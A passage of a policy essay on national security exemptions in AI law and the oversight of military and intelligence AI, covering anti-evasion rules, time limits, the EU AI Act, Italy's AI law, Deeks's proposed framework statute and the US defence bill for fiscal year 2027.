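The main drawback is that cooperation becomes harder. A joint counter-terrorism centre with one shared platform loses the exemption for the police side of its work, so it must either accept civilian duties for the platform or run two separate systems. Separate systems cost more, and analysts may miss connections between cases. But joint work of this kind is also where the label "national security" is least reliable.

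### Who decides, and who keeps the record

In both the EU and the United States, the body that wants the exemption is usually the first to decide whether it qualifies. Giving that decision to someone who does not benefit from the exemption adds the burden of an application to Q and increases the exempt channel's delay, D. It also makes a weak claim riskier, because a refusal leaves a record. The closest precedent is the US banking rule that stops a troubled bank from changing its charter if its current supervisor objects.

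Yew and colleagues similarly propose that independent third parties assess risk for the EU Act's categories, to close what they call a "self-grading loophole". They also report that the Act limits outside assessment for now on the grounds that certifiers lack experience. Qualified assessors would be even scarcer for classified systems, because they would also need a security clearance. A judge who already approves surveillance, or an inspector outside the agency's chain of command, would be a more realistic choice.

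An independent decision-maker sees mainly what the applicant presents, and may come to approve every application. Review need not cause much delay, because the law can let an agency start at once and request approval within 24 hours, as the EU AI Act does for urgent live facial recognition. Review reduces secrecy only in that one more office knows about the system.

Proposals often leave this question open. ECNL wanted authorities to assess every national security exemption for strict necessity and proportionality, but its paper did not specify which authorities, and the article it drafted omitted the condition. The article provided only that exemptions would be "without prejudice" to EU law where an activity is subject to it. Governments dispute which security activities are subject to EU law, so the clause would have settled little.

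A duty to record each claim is less burdensome than a duty to get approval. It barely changes Q, but it raises E because a later inspector, court or parliamentary committee has a record to examine. A useful entry would list the system and its supplier, the purpose, the official who decided, the reasons, and any other body that asked for the work. The last item would reveal a police force using an intelligence service as a substitute for its own tool.

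Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian campaign group, has asked its government for a protocol that narrowly defines national security uses of AI and separates them from criminal investigations, according to EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025). The group also wants a public register of all public-sector AI systems, including those used for national security, and a way to suspend a system immediately if it violates fundamental rights. It gives the example of a government that cites national security to put a protest under AI surveillance and so avoids the EU AI Act's stricter rules for policing.

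The protocol is the easiest of these to defend, because an adversary would learn almost nothing from its published definitions. An adversary could learn a good deal from a public register entry for a tool used to find foreign spies, but a classified register with published totals would keep most of the deterrent effect. Each agency could hold its own entries to avoid creating a central target for hackers, and the inspector would be entitled to read all of them.

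No study has measured whether recording exemption claims in a register reduces routing in AI. The case for a register rests on the secrecy that Schwab and colleagues encountered when they mapped AI rules. The register would lift that secrecy for the inspector but not for the public. It fails if officials fill it with stock phrases or nobody reads it.

### Checking data and training records at re-entry

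A developer that expects to sell to civilians later can save the cost C now by building its system under the exemption, where nobody asks about training data. It loses that saving if the civilian buyer or its regulator must check how it collected the data and tested the system when the system moves to civilian use. The developer has then only postponed the cost, and reconstructing records years later is usually more expensive than keeping them.

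Research practice suggests that the risk is real. Yew and colleagues point to "data laundering", in which companies put datasets collected for research to commercial use. This also happens by accident, because large organisations often don't know where their data came from. An army's data is likely to be harder to trace than a university's, since some of it is secret even within the army.

The check therefore has to begin before a system comes back under the ordinary rules. A developer working under an exemption would keep a sealed file on its data sources, its tests and the system's known weaknesses. A cleared assessor would open the file only if someone wanted to use the system outside the exemption. Without a file, the system would stay in the exempt channel until the developer had tested it again.

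If a check applies only when someone modifies the software, users will avoid modifying it. Yew and colleagues foresee this under the EU AI Act, whose heavier duties can fall on a user that makes a "substantial modification". To avoid them, a user might steer a model with written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same. A new use is a better trigger for the check because it changes who the system affects, even when the code stays the same.

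Keeping the file causes little delay, but the check could keep a useful tool from a police force or a hospital for months. That would be harmful in a disaster, so the check needs an emergency exception with a short deadline. Secrecy is the harder problem, because the cleared assessor may be able to tell the hospital only that the system passed, and the hospital would then depend on a judgement it cannot examine.

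### A common floor and the objection from war

A common floor raises C inside the exempt channel, so anyone moving there gains less. It does not depend on classifying the activity correctly, so it still works when the other rules fail. Spain and Portugal's equal capital rule for banks worked this way before the financial crisis.

Italy's AI law sets a few minimum requirements for the national security work it otherwise excludes. *Italy’s Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, mentions only that this work must respect fundamental rights, but Article 6 also forbids excluded bodies from letting AI interfere with democratic institutions and free debate. Developers must use data and processes whose correctness, reliability, security and quality are guaranteed and overseen, in proportion to the sector. A later regulation is to set out how these requirements apply to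 the intelligence services, and to public bodies and private companies that work exclusively for national security.

Including private companies is valuable because a contractor can't avoid the floor by pointing out that it isn't an intelligence service. But the floor omits the law's provisions on human oversight and on cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the text does not identify who will oversee data quality. Article 3 also provides that the law creates no obligations beyond those in the EU Act. A ministry could argue that the floor therefore imposes no duties, because the EU Act imposes none on excluded systems, though the better reading is that Article 6 sets its duties expressly for these bodies.

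The main objection to any broad rule is that drafters who were thinking of banks and hospitals will write requirements that don't suit war. A civilian standard may demand representative data when the enemy changed its equipment last week. It may require a human to confirm each output of a system that defends a ship against missiles arriving within seconds. Legislators can also keep adding to minimum requirements once they exist, and after ten years the exempt channel may carry most of the burdens it was meant to remove.

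This objection is decisive against applying the whole EU Act to armies, and even campaigners for wide scope accepted much of it. In its proposed recital, ECNL agreed that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military activities. It also cited humanitarian and human rights law, and the principles for responsible military AI that NATO adopted in 2021. ECNL defended common rules on the grounds that the draft Act's requirements were "very basic" and mostly ensured that systems are accurate, robust and secure and work as specified. Armies want those qualities too, though they may measure them differently.

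The objection is much weaker against a minimum of four duties: testing the system for the use in question, knowing where its data came from, naming the official who accepts the risk, and keeping a record. None of these requires publication, notice to a target or a civilian certificate. In an emergency, a commander could waive any of them in writing for a limited time, and someone outside the unit would review the waiver afterwards. A limit on additions, such as a rule that only the legislature may make them, would address the slower danger that the list keeps growing.

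Waivers are also the most likely way for the floor to fail. If every project is treated as urgent and every urgent project gets a waiver, the floor applies to none of them. The rotation of bank examiners showed that two overseers can apply the same rules with different severity, so a reviewer inside the same ministry may object to few waivers. A government could at least publish the number of waivers without naming any system.

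### Anti-evasion rules

An anti-evasion rule disregards an arrangement whose main purpose was to get lighter rules. It raises both E and Q, because a sham arrangement no longer qualifies for the lighter rules. As with the US rule for swaps, it does not stop an actor from qualifying through a real change that takes little effort.

In AI, the easiest real change may be to put a person between the system and the decision. Yew and colleagues describe a provider that runs its model outside the EU and sends the results to staff there, who make decisions affecting people in Europe. The provider could argue that the EU receives a human decision and no AI output. An intelligence service could make the same argument if an analyst glances at an AI-generated list of names before it goes to detectives. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the analyst's review may change very little.

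Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state plainly that systems with such a human "veneer" stay within scope. This is better than a rule about motive, because nobody has to prove why the analyst was there. A similar rule could require police who act on an exempt system's output to treat that output as if it came from a police system, however many people handled it first.

Motive-based rules also need a sanction other than fines when the defendant is a public agency. Stopping the use of the tool, or excluding its results from a prosecution, would matter more to the officials involved. Such rules also create uncertainty. An agency that moves a tool for good reasons may fear that a court will later treat the move as evasion, so the rule should protect moves that an independent official approved in advance. Yew and colleagues also concede that loopholes can lead to socially useful innovation.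 A broad anti-evasion rule would apply to some of that innovation too.

### One supervisor for a whole provider

When different authorities supervise a supplier's products, none of them may notice that its "separate" security version is the civilian version relabelled. A single supervisor is more likely to notice, which raises E. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the EU some way towards single supervision. The amended Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over a provider's AI system if the provider, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model on which the system is based.

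The change still leaves supervision divided among several authorities. A firm that builds its tool on another company's model still answers to a national authority for the tool. The AI Office's sole authority does not extend to systems that police or border authorities provide themselves, or to customers outside the provider's group. So if a model developer sells its own analysis tool to a city's police, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police. Neither gains any power over a copy of the tool that an intelligence service uses for national security.

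The national authority can ask the AI Office to investigate a developer, but the Office has up to four months to announce whether it will act, which is slow if police are using the tool every day. Extending a single supervisor's remit to the exempt channel would also concentrate many agencies' secrets in one place, which governments would resist with good reason. A single supervisor can also do its job badly, as AIG's did. This rule seems more useful for suppliers, which hold the model and most of the evidence, than for the agencies that buy from them.

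### Time limits

An exemption without an end date lets an actor pay the qualifying cost Q once and keep saving indefinitely. In the earlier invented example, a firm paid 8 for a defence subsidiary and saved 7 on each product. If the exemption expired before the second product and the firm had to qualify again at the same cost, it would pay 16 to save 14, a net loss of 2.

The calculation changes if renewal is easier than the first application. At a renewal cost of 2, the firm is ahead by 4 after two products, so a time limit works only if the firm must show again at renewal that the use still qualifies. The one-year limit on NSPM-11 waivers and the 180-day rule for covert actions disclosed only to the Gang of Eight are existing time limits, but neither shows that renewal is more than a formality.

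A time limit can expire at a terrible moment, such as during a hostage rescue. The law could let existing uses continue until the reviewer decides, while barring new ones. Time limits do not reduce secrecy, and they also help correct honest errors, where a system changes gradually and nobody revisits the original decision.

### One tool for a police force and an intelligence service

A supplier sells the data-analysis tool from the earlier examples to both a city police force and an intelligence service. The police want to search for drug dealers. They can use their own copy of the tool or ask the service to run the searches. The numbers that follow are invented.

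Using their own copy costs the police 10 a year: 6 for compliance, 2 for delay, and 2 for expected sanctions and exposure. The same searches cost 3 in the exempt channel, 1 for each of these items. Q is 1, which covers an agreement between the two bodies and a secure connection.

**An agency-based exemption** covers anything that the service buys or runs. If the police ask the service to do the searches, they reduce their burden by 6, from 10 to 3 + 1 = 4, without breaking any rule. The supplier must still meet civilian requirements for the copy it sells to the police, but it can remove the safeguards from the service's copy.

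**An exclusive-purpose test** makes the same arrangement unlawful, because a search for drug dealers on behalf of the police has a policing purpose. The law also covers the supplier's offer to both customers, so the service receives a product built to civilian standards. But nobody records claims of exemption, and the service could describe the search as counter-terrorism. If there is a 5% chance that this comes out, and the collapsed trials and damages would then cost 20, the expected cost is 1. The total cost to the police is now 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and they still gain 5, so their incentive has hardly changed even though the arrangement is unlawful.

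**An exclusive-purpose test with a floor and a re-entry check** adds two costs. The floor costs the service 3, for testing, data checks and a log of who requested each search. The re-entry check costs the police 2, because it covers results as well as software, so they must establish how reliable a list of names is before acting on it. If nobody reads the log, the chance of discovery stays at 5% and the total is 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the police gain nothing by going through the service. If an inspector samples the log and the chance rises to 30%, the expected penalty rises to 6 and the total to 15, so the police lose 5 by going through the service.

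| Route | Agency-based exemption | Exclusive-purpose test | Exclusive-purpose test, floor and re-entry check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service searches at the police's request | Open | Closed in law, but a false label is hard to detect | Closed in law, and the log can expose a false label |
| The service lends its copy to the police | Open | Closed, though development records may be missing | Closed, and the police can have the records checked |
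| The supplier makes a weaker version for the service alone | Open | Open, if a second version is worth its cost | Open only down to the floor |
| The service passes on names from its own searches | Open | Open | Open, but the police must check the results |
| Gain to the police from requesting searches | 6 | 5 | 0 if nobody reads the log, −5 if an inspector does |

The last row omits the third design's effect on the service's legitimate searches for foreign spies, which now cost 6 instead of 3, so the public gets less intelligence work for its money. A lighter floor that cost only 1 would reduce this burden, and the police would still lose 3 by routing their searches through the service if an inspector read the log. A light floor with an inspected log therefore deters more than a heavy floor with an unread one, and it burdens legitimate work less.

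The names that the service finds in its own work remain the hardest route to deal with. A total ban on sharing them would stop an analyst who found evidence of a planned murder from telling the police, and no legislature would or should accept that. The check on results lets the information through but stops detectives from treating a name on the list as evidence in itself. It would do less about a service that widened its own searches because it knew what the detectives hoped to receive.

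## Oversight that works inside the exempt channel

Even well-drafted scope rules leave some AI outside the ordinary law, because some military and intelligence work belongs outside it, but someone still has to oversee that work. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, argues that AI makes this oversight harder. The first black box is national security secrecy. The second is the AI itself, since its users, and often its programmers, cannot tell why it reached a result.

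Inspection by cleared officials and testing by outside researchers both work poorly on classified AI models. A cleared inspector can read a secret file and follow the reasoning of the officer who wrote it, but will find little reasoning to follow in a model. Outside researchers can test an opaque commercial model on thousands of cases, but they don't have access to a classified one.

Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and highlights its account of how this affects particular overseers. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed or how much autonomy it had. They may not even know that officials used AI to write an important intelligence report, so they can't tell which incidents to investigate.

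In *The Double Black Box*, her own summary in Just Security, Deeks writes that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, and that outsiders with different priorities help to correct both.

### The framework statute

Her main proposal is a statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the US law on covert action. The statute's reach would depend on the definition of "high-risk", which her summary doesn't give. A definition limited to systems that act without a human would miss software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, while one that covered every tool contributing to a military decision would include weather forecasts. The 2024 framework that President Trump rescinded offers a middle course by listing uses according to their consequences. Under that approach, the tool that joins phone, travel and payment records would be high-risk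 when a flag could lead to someone's detention, but not when an analyst used it to map a smuggling network's bank accounts.

Under the covert action model, the president would have to approve a high-risk use before it began. A president can't approve each output of a system that produces hundreds a day, so approval would have to cover a type of use, such as ranking people for surveillance in a given region. As with covert action, the signature would mainly stop a president from later denying knowledge of the use. Deeks also wants the executive to review high-risk tools through an interagency process, whether or not Congress legislates. She would model it on the processes that Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings and, reportedly, offensive cyber operations. This would give diplomats and lawyers from other departments a say, but a later president could abolish it.

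The statute would also require the executive to report to Congress, as it already does on covert action and risky cyber operations, and to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as the War Powers Resolution requires for hostilities. If Congress can't agree on the whole statute, Deeks would settle for a reporting duty alone, which would drop the presidential signature but still give legislators a reason to ask questions.

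Her outright prohibition is on AI in nuclear command and control. This is wider than a ban on letting AI decide to launch, because command and control normally includes the warning and communications systems that inform the decision. The last element is a joint committee of both houses on AI, with a permanent staff and a national security subcommittee.

### Where the covert action model fits badly

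A president can approve covert operations one at a time. Patel objects that AI supporting battlefield command may run continuously in the background, so Congress would have to decide which outputs or incidents warrant a notice.

The 2026 war with Iran shows how large the mismatch is between strike-by-strike notice and the pace of AI-assisted targeting. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer about the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI targeting software. According to the declaration, a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or roughly one target every three minutes. If a rule had required notice within 48 hours of each strike, about 1,000 strikes would have passed before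 the first notice was due, and the committees would then have received more notices than they could handle.

An agency could instead notify its oversight committee when it first uses a system in a new role, when the underlying model changes, after a serious error, or when operators begin to treat the output very differently. Suppose analysts reject 5% of a tool's suggestions in March and 0.5% in June. Either the tool has improved or the analysts have stopped checking, and the committee should find out which. These notices would be few enough for a committee to follow, but the triggers would need thresholds, because suppliers update their models constantly and an agency could describe almost any update as minor.

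The covert action rules sometimes restrict a briefing to eight congressional leaders, who critics say can't consult experts about it. This would be worse with AI, since a legislator may need an engineer's help to understand the briefing. A statute could set separate disclosure rules for the operation and the AI tool it uses. A target's identity may justify a restricted briefing, but the tool's error rate in testing usually reveals much less, so the full committees and their technical staff could see it.

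Those staff may not exist yet. Patel asks whether members and their aides have the expertise to evaluate training data or simulations, and Deeks's joint committee is the proposal's best answer. The existing defence and intelligence committees would presumably resist losing work to it, as they have resisted losing work to each other.

Deeks also feared that Congress would not want to take on this oversight, because both parties agree that AI is essential to competing with China. Senators have since introduced a series of military AI bills, in May and June 2026, so that fear now looks too pessimistic about Congress's interest, though not necessarily about the results.

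### What different overseers can do

An overseer's title is a poor guide to its power. A commissioner may be able to halt an operation, while an inspector general with a large staff can only make recommendations.

| Overseer | Sees classified systems | Can stop a use | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general (US) | Yes, unless the defence secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | No | Unclassified reports |
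| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | In counterterrorism programmes | No | Unclassified reports |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | What the government shows it | Can refuse or limit surveillance | Redacted opinions, after declassification |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (UK) | Yes | Can refuse warrants | Annual report, from which the prime minister can remove material |
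| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (Canada) | Yes, except cabinet secrets | No | Redacted reviews |
| TIB, the prior-approval commission (Netherlands) | The agency's request | Yes, before use | Annual report |
| CTIVD, the review committee (Netherlands) | Yes, with direct access to agency systems | In some cases | Public reports with secret annexes |

The American inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, have broad access but depend on the president for appointments. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The same month he removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. Deeks suggests the board as a possible model for an expert overseer of security AI. It has examined AI indirectly, in a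 report on facial recognition at airport checkpoints. Patel thinks it would need a much wider mission and more money to cover the field. It would also need protection against removals that leave it without a quorum.

Agencies have internal overseers too. Patel notes that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need for oversight, and that chief AI officers have to both promote AI and make sure it is safe. Splitting these two roles would remove the conflict of interest, though she warns that the officials responsible for safety might then lose touch with operations. She proposes minimum staffing levels set by Congress and direct reporting lines to the committees.

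The surveillance court is the only US body in the table that can refuse a government request. Deeks expects it to ask about training data and error rates when the government applies to monitor an individual. Patel doubts that it would do so unprompted and wants Congress to require the government to disclose this information. Much surveillance also goes ahead without the court reviewing each case. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government targeted nearly 300,000 people abroad in 2024 without individual orders. But the court periodically reviews the programme's ground rules, and it could use those reviews to set conditions on AI for the whole programme.

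In Britain, an interception warrant normally needs approval from both a minister and a judicial commissioner before it takes effect. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said in 2025 that AI was "transforming our public authorities", according to Computer Weekly, which reported that it could extend investigations to far more people. AI is difficult for his office to oversee because a warrant concerns the collection of data, and much of what AI changes happens afterwards. Under similar warrants, two agencies could hold the same lawfully collected records, with one searching them by hand and the other using AI to summarise the life of everyone in them.

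Since 2024, British law has also allowed agencies to use a lighter procedure to hold datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner approves a category of data, and the agency can then add datasets to it without asking again. A high-volume AI system would need this kind of approval, but the weak point is that the agency decides whether a new dataset fits the category.

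Canada's review agency cannot halt the activities it reviews, but it can follow an issue across every department that does security work. One of its reviews examined the border agency's automated sorting of air passengers. The border agency could not consistently justify the indicators it used to pick out passengers, which created a risk of discrimination, and it kept too few records for anyone to verify every decision. The reviewers found what a court would have wanted to know, but the review did not help the passengers sorted in the meantime.

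The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies, TIB and CTIVD. The services need TIB's approval before they use certain powers, including some automated analysis of intercepted metadata, and a refusal binds the minister. CTIVD checks what happens afterwards. In 2022 it reported that the law lacked adequate safeguards for the automated tools the services used to search huge collections of online data. The same year, its complaints department ordered them to delete five bulk datasets. The services had complained that prior approval was too slow and too rigid against hackers who change their methods daily, so a temporary law in force since 2024 moved some control over cyber operations from TIB to CTIVD, which can now halt those operations while they are running.

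That arrangement suits AI better than the covert action model does. Approval before use works for the decision to start a programme, but a model's behaviour can change with its data, and reviewers can only detect that change while the model is in use. But none of the bodies in the table was designed to certify AI systems. They mostly examine surveillance powers and agency conduct, so an algorithm that sorts data the agency already holds may get little attention until something goes wrong.

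### Privacy International's study of British agencies

In *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tried to establish from outside how intelligence agencies use AI and what rules apply, using Britain as its main example. The group drew on leaked documents, procurement notices, policy papers and officials' public statements. It concluded that agencies appear to use AI to gather and make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

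In July 2025 the British government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which backs start-ups, another £330 million over four years for technology with both civilian and security uses. Amazon has reportedly hosted the intelligence agencies' data under a contract signed in 2021. Funding and data hosting show that an agency could run large-scale analysis, but not what it analyses. In 2024, though, the heads of MI6 and the CIA confirmed that their services used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large datasets.

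The study finds that the British government continues to exempt intelligence agencies from many rules even when it regulates. The group concludes that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences". *Scope and key definitions*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, confirms the first finding. It says that neither the UK's general data protection law nor its law enforcement rules apply to the intelligence services or to anyone, including contractors, who processes personal data on their behalf.

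The second finding goes further than the method can support. The services do have guardrails, since they fall under a separate part of the Data Protection Act and the commissioners can refuse their warrants. Whether those guardrails restrain AI in practice depends on internal policies and warrant conditions that a campaign group cannot read. The study best shows how little a determined outsider can find out. The government does not appear to have responded to it publicly. Leveson's office could test much of it without naming a target, by reporting how many AI tools the agencies run on personal data and how many an independent person has checked.

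### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress is closer to binding rules on military AI than it has been before. The rules would come through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate committee's version for fiscal year 2027 draws on several of the bills from May and June, mainly one by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Sen. Coons's office, 2026), sets a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping continuous human oversight. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

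Section 1647 of the Senate version would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". They would have to understand the setting in which a system operates and be able to supervise it, intervene or end its use of force. The Pentagon would have to sort systems by how much human judgement they need, test them in realistic conditions and keep a repository of failures. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. That may be the bill's most useful requirement for Deeks's problem, because it would give investigators records to read when they can't question an algorithm.

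The Senate text would also ban the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and from letting autonomous weapons apply lethal force without appropriate human judgement. A third ban covers monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States, as Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it. The same three prohibitions appear in the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office. Her bill would have let the defence secretary waive the weapons ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained human. Just Security finds that the Senate text drops this waiver, which makes the ban stricter on paper and more dependent on how the undefined word "appropriate" is interpreted. The nuclear ban is also narrower than the one Deeks wants, since it would still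 allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

Under the House version, the Pentagon would write much of this itself. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and Section 1524 would order an update of the directive on autonomous weapons. The update would have to cover AI that supports or influences decisions about force, as well as the weapons, which is a strength of the House text. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used such tools heavily to plan strikes in Iran, and that the proposal would require some governance for them too (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

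Neither version creates an overseer outside the Pentagon. The operational testing office that would check the systems is part of the Defense Department, and this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the Coons–Reed bill included an annual report to Congress, which is the minimum outside oversight needs. The bill applies only to the Defense Department, so it covers the National Security Agency but not the CIA or the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security. An administration that wanted to avoid the new rules could move some analysis to either of those.

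The bill's fate is still uncertain. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A week earlier, a Senate vote to take up its own version had failed at 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes required. In September POGO, a watchdog group, wrote that negotiators from the two chambers might have to work from the Senate committee's text rather than one passed by the full Senate. They still faced disputes in November. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported one over weapons cooperation that has little to do with AI safeguards but could still delay them. Final votes on a compromise usually come in December or January.

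A separate House bill from July goes further on targeting. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI for the first five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The check would be slow, partly by design. For lethal uses, the same bill would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so the loosest of the three would be enough. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) similarly argues that control involves more than who takes the final action.

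Advocates outside Congress mostly want the safeguards in statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the department can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October while the negotiations were pending, also calls for strong guardrails in this year's bill to protect safety and uphold ethics and the department's legal obligations.

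Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, reaches a similar conclusion, though he views the administration more favourably. In his half of an article with Horowitz, he urges Congress to enact the main elements of NSPM-11: the revised weapons rules once they appear, the testing and accountability mechanisms, and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. He also wants funding for staff, computing power and independent evaluation. A law would give companies and allies a commitment that outlasts one president.

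There is a good case for a statute on testing and funding, because it would turn a policy into a funded legal duty. The case is weaker for the surveillance ban, which would add nothing unless Congress also decided what is unlawful. The weapons rules raise a question of timing, because if Congress promises to enact a directive it hasn't seen, it lets the department it means to bind write the law.

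### Whether commanders and internal testing are enough

The argument against these measures is that the armed forces already have the right people in charge. A commander is legally responsible for an unlawful strike, knows the mission and has strong reason to avoid equipment that fails. Internal testers have the security clearances, the data and the authority to recommend against a purchase. Outside reviewers add delay and increase the risk of leaks, and few of them understand targeting.

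Internal testing finds problems. In early tests of Maven, the software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. No congressional committee would have discovered this by itself. Commanders can use such results to judge when not to trust the tool. An army that ran these tests honestly and acted on the results would be safer than one with a powerful inspector and no tests.

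Oversight after the test is less reassuring. The American military used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, but the public learned of this from a book published in March 2026. During the Iran campaign, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Just Security reports that nobody has publicly blamed AI for the strike, and that the latest accounts say commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those accounts are right, the internal system produced warnings that the chain of command ignored. By July the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had been held accountable for the decision.

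AI also leaves commanders responsible for decisions they know less about. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first day of that campaign, ten times what it could process before Maven. An officer who approves a target every few minutes can hardly examine the data behind each one, and people under pressure tend to accept what a machine suggests. The officer remains legally responsible, but if the system kept no record of why it chose a target, a court martial would have trouble telling a reckless approval from an honest mistake.

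Internal oversight is also easy to understaff and underfund. A defence act set up an AI steering committee at the Pentagon without dedicated staff or budget, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which expects the committee's busy senior members to be tempted to delegate the work. Government auditors had already found the Pentagon's responsible AI office short of staff. Michael Horowitz regards a human chain of command as the right basis for governing military AI, but says it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

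Command responsibility and internal testing are therefore necessary, but somebody outside the chain of command must also be able to read the results. This need not slow operations much. A cleared inspector could compare the test reports with the logs a month later, without approving each strike or sitting in the operations room, and could order a halt to a type of use if operators had stopped checking the output. Gizmodo reports that a bill by Senator Adam Schiff would provide two of the things such oversight needs, detailed records for later review and protection for whistleblowers. The power to order a halt is harder to obtain, and in the United States neither an inspector general nor the oversight board has it.
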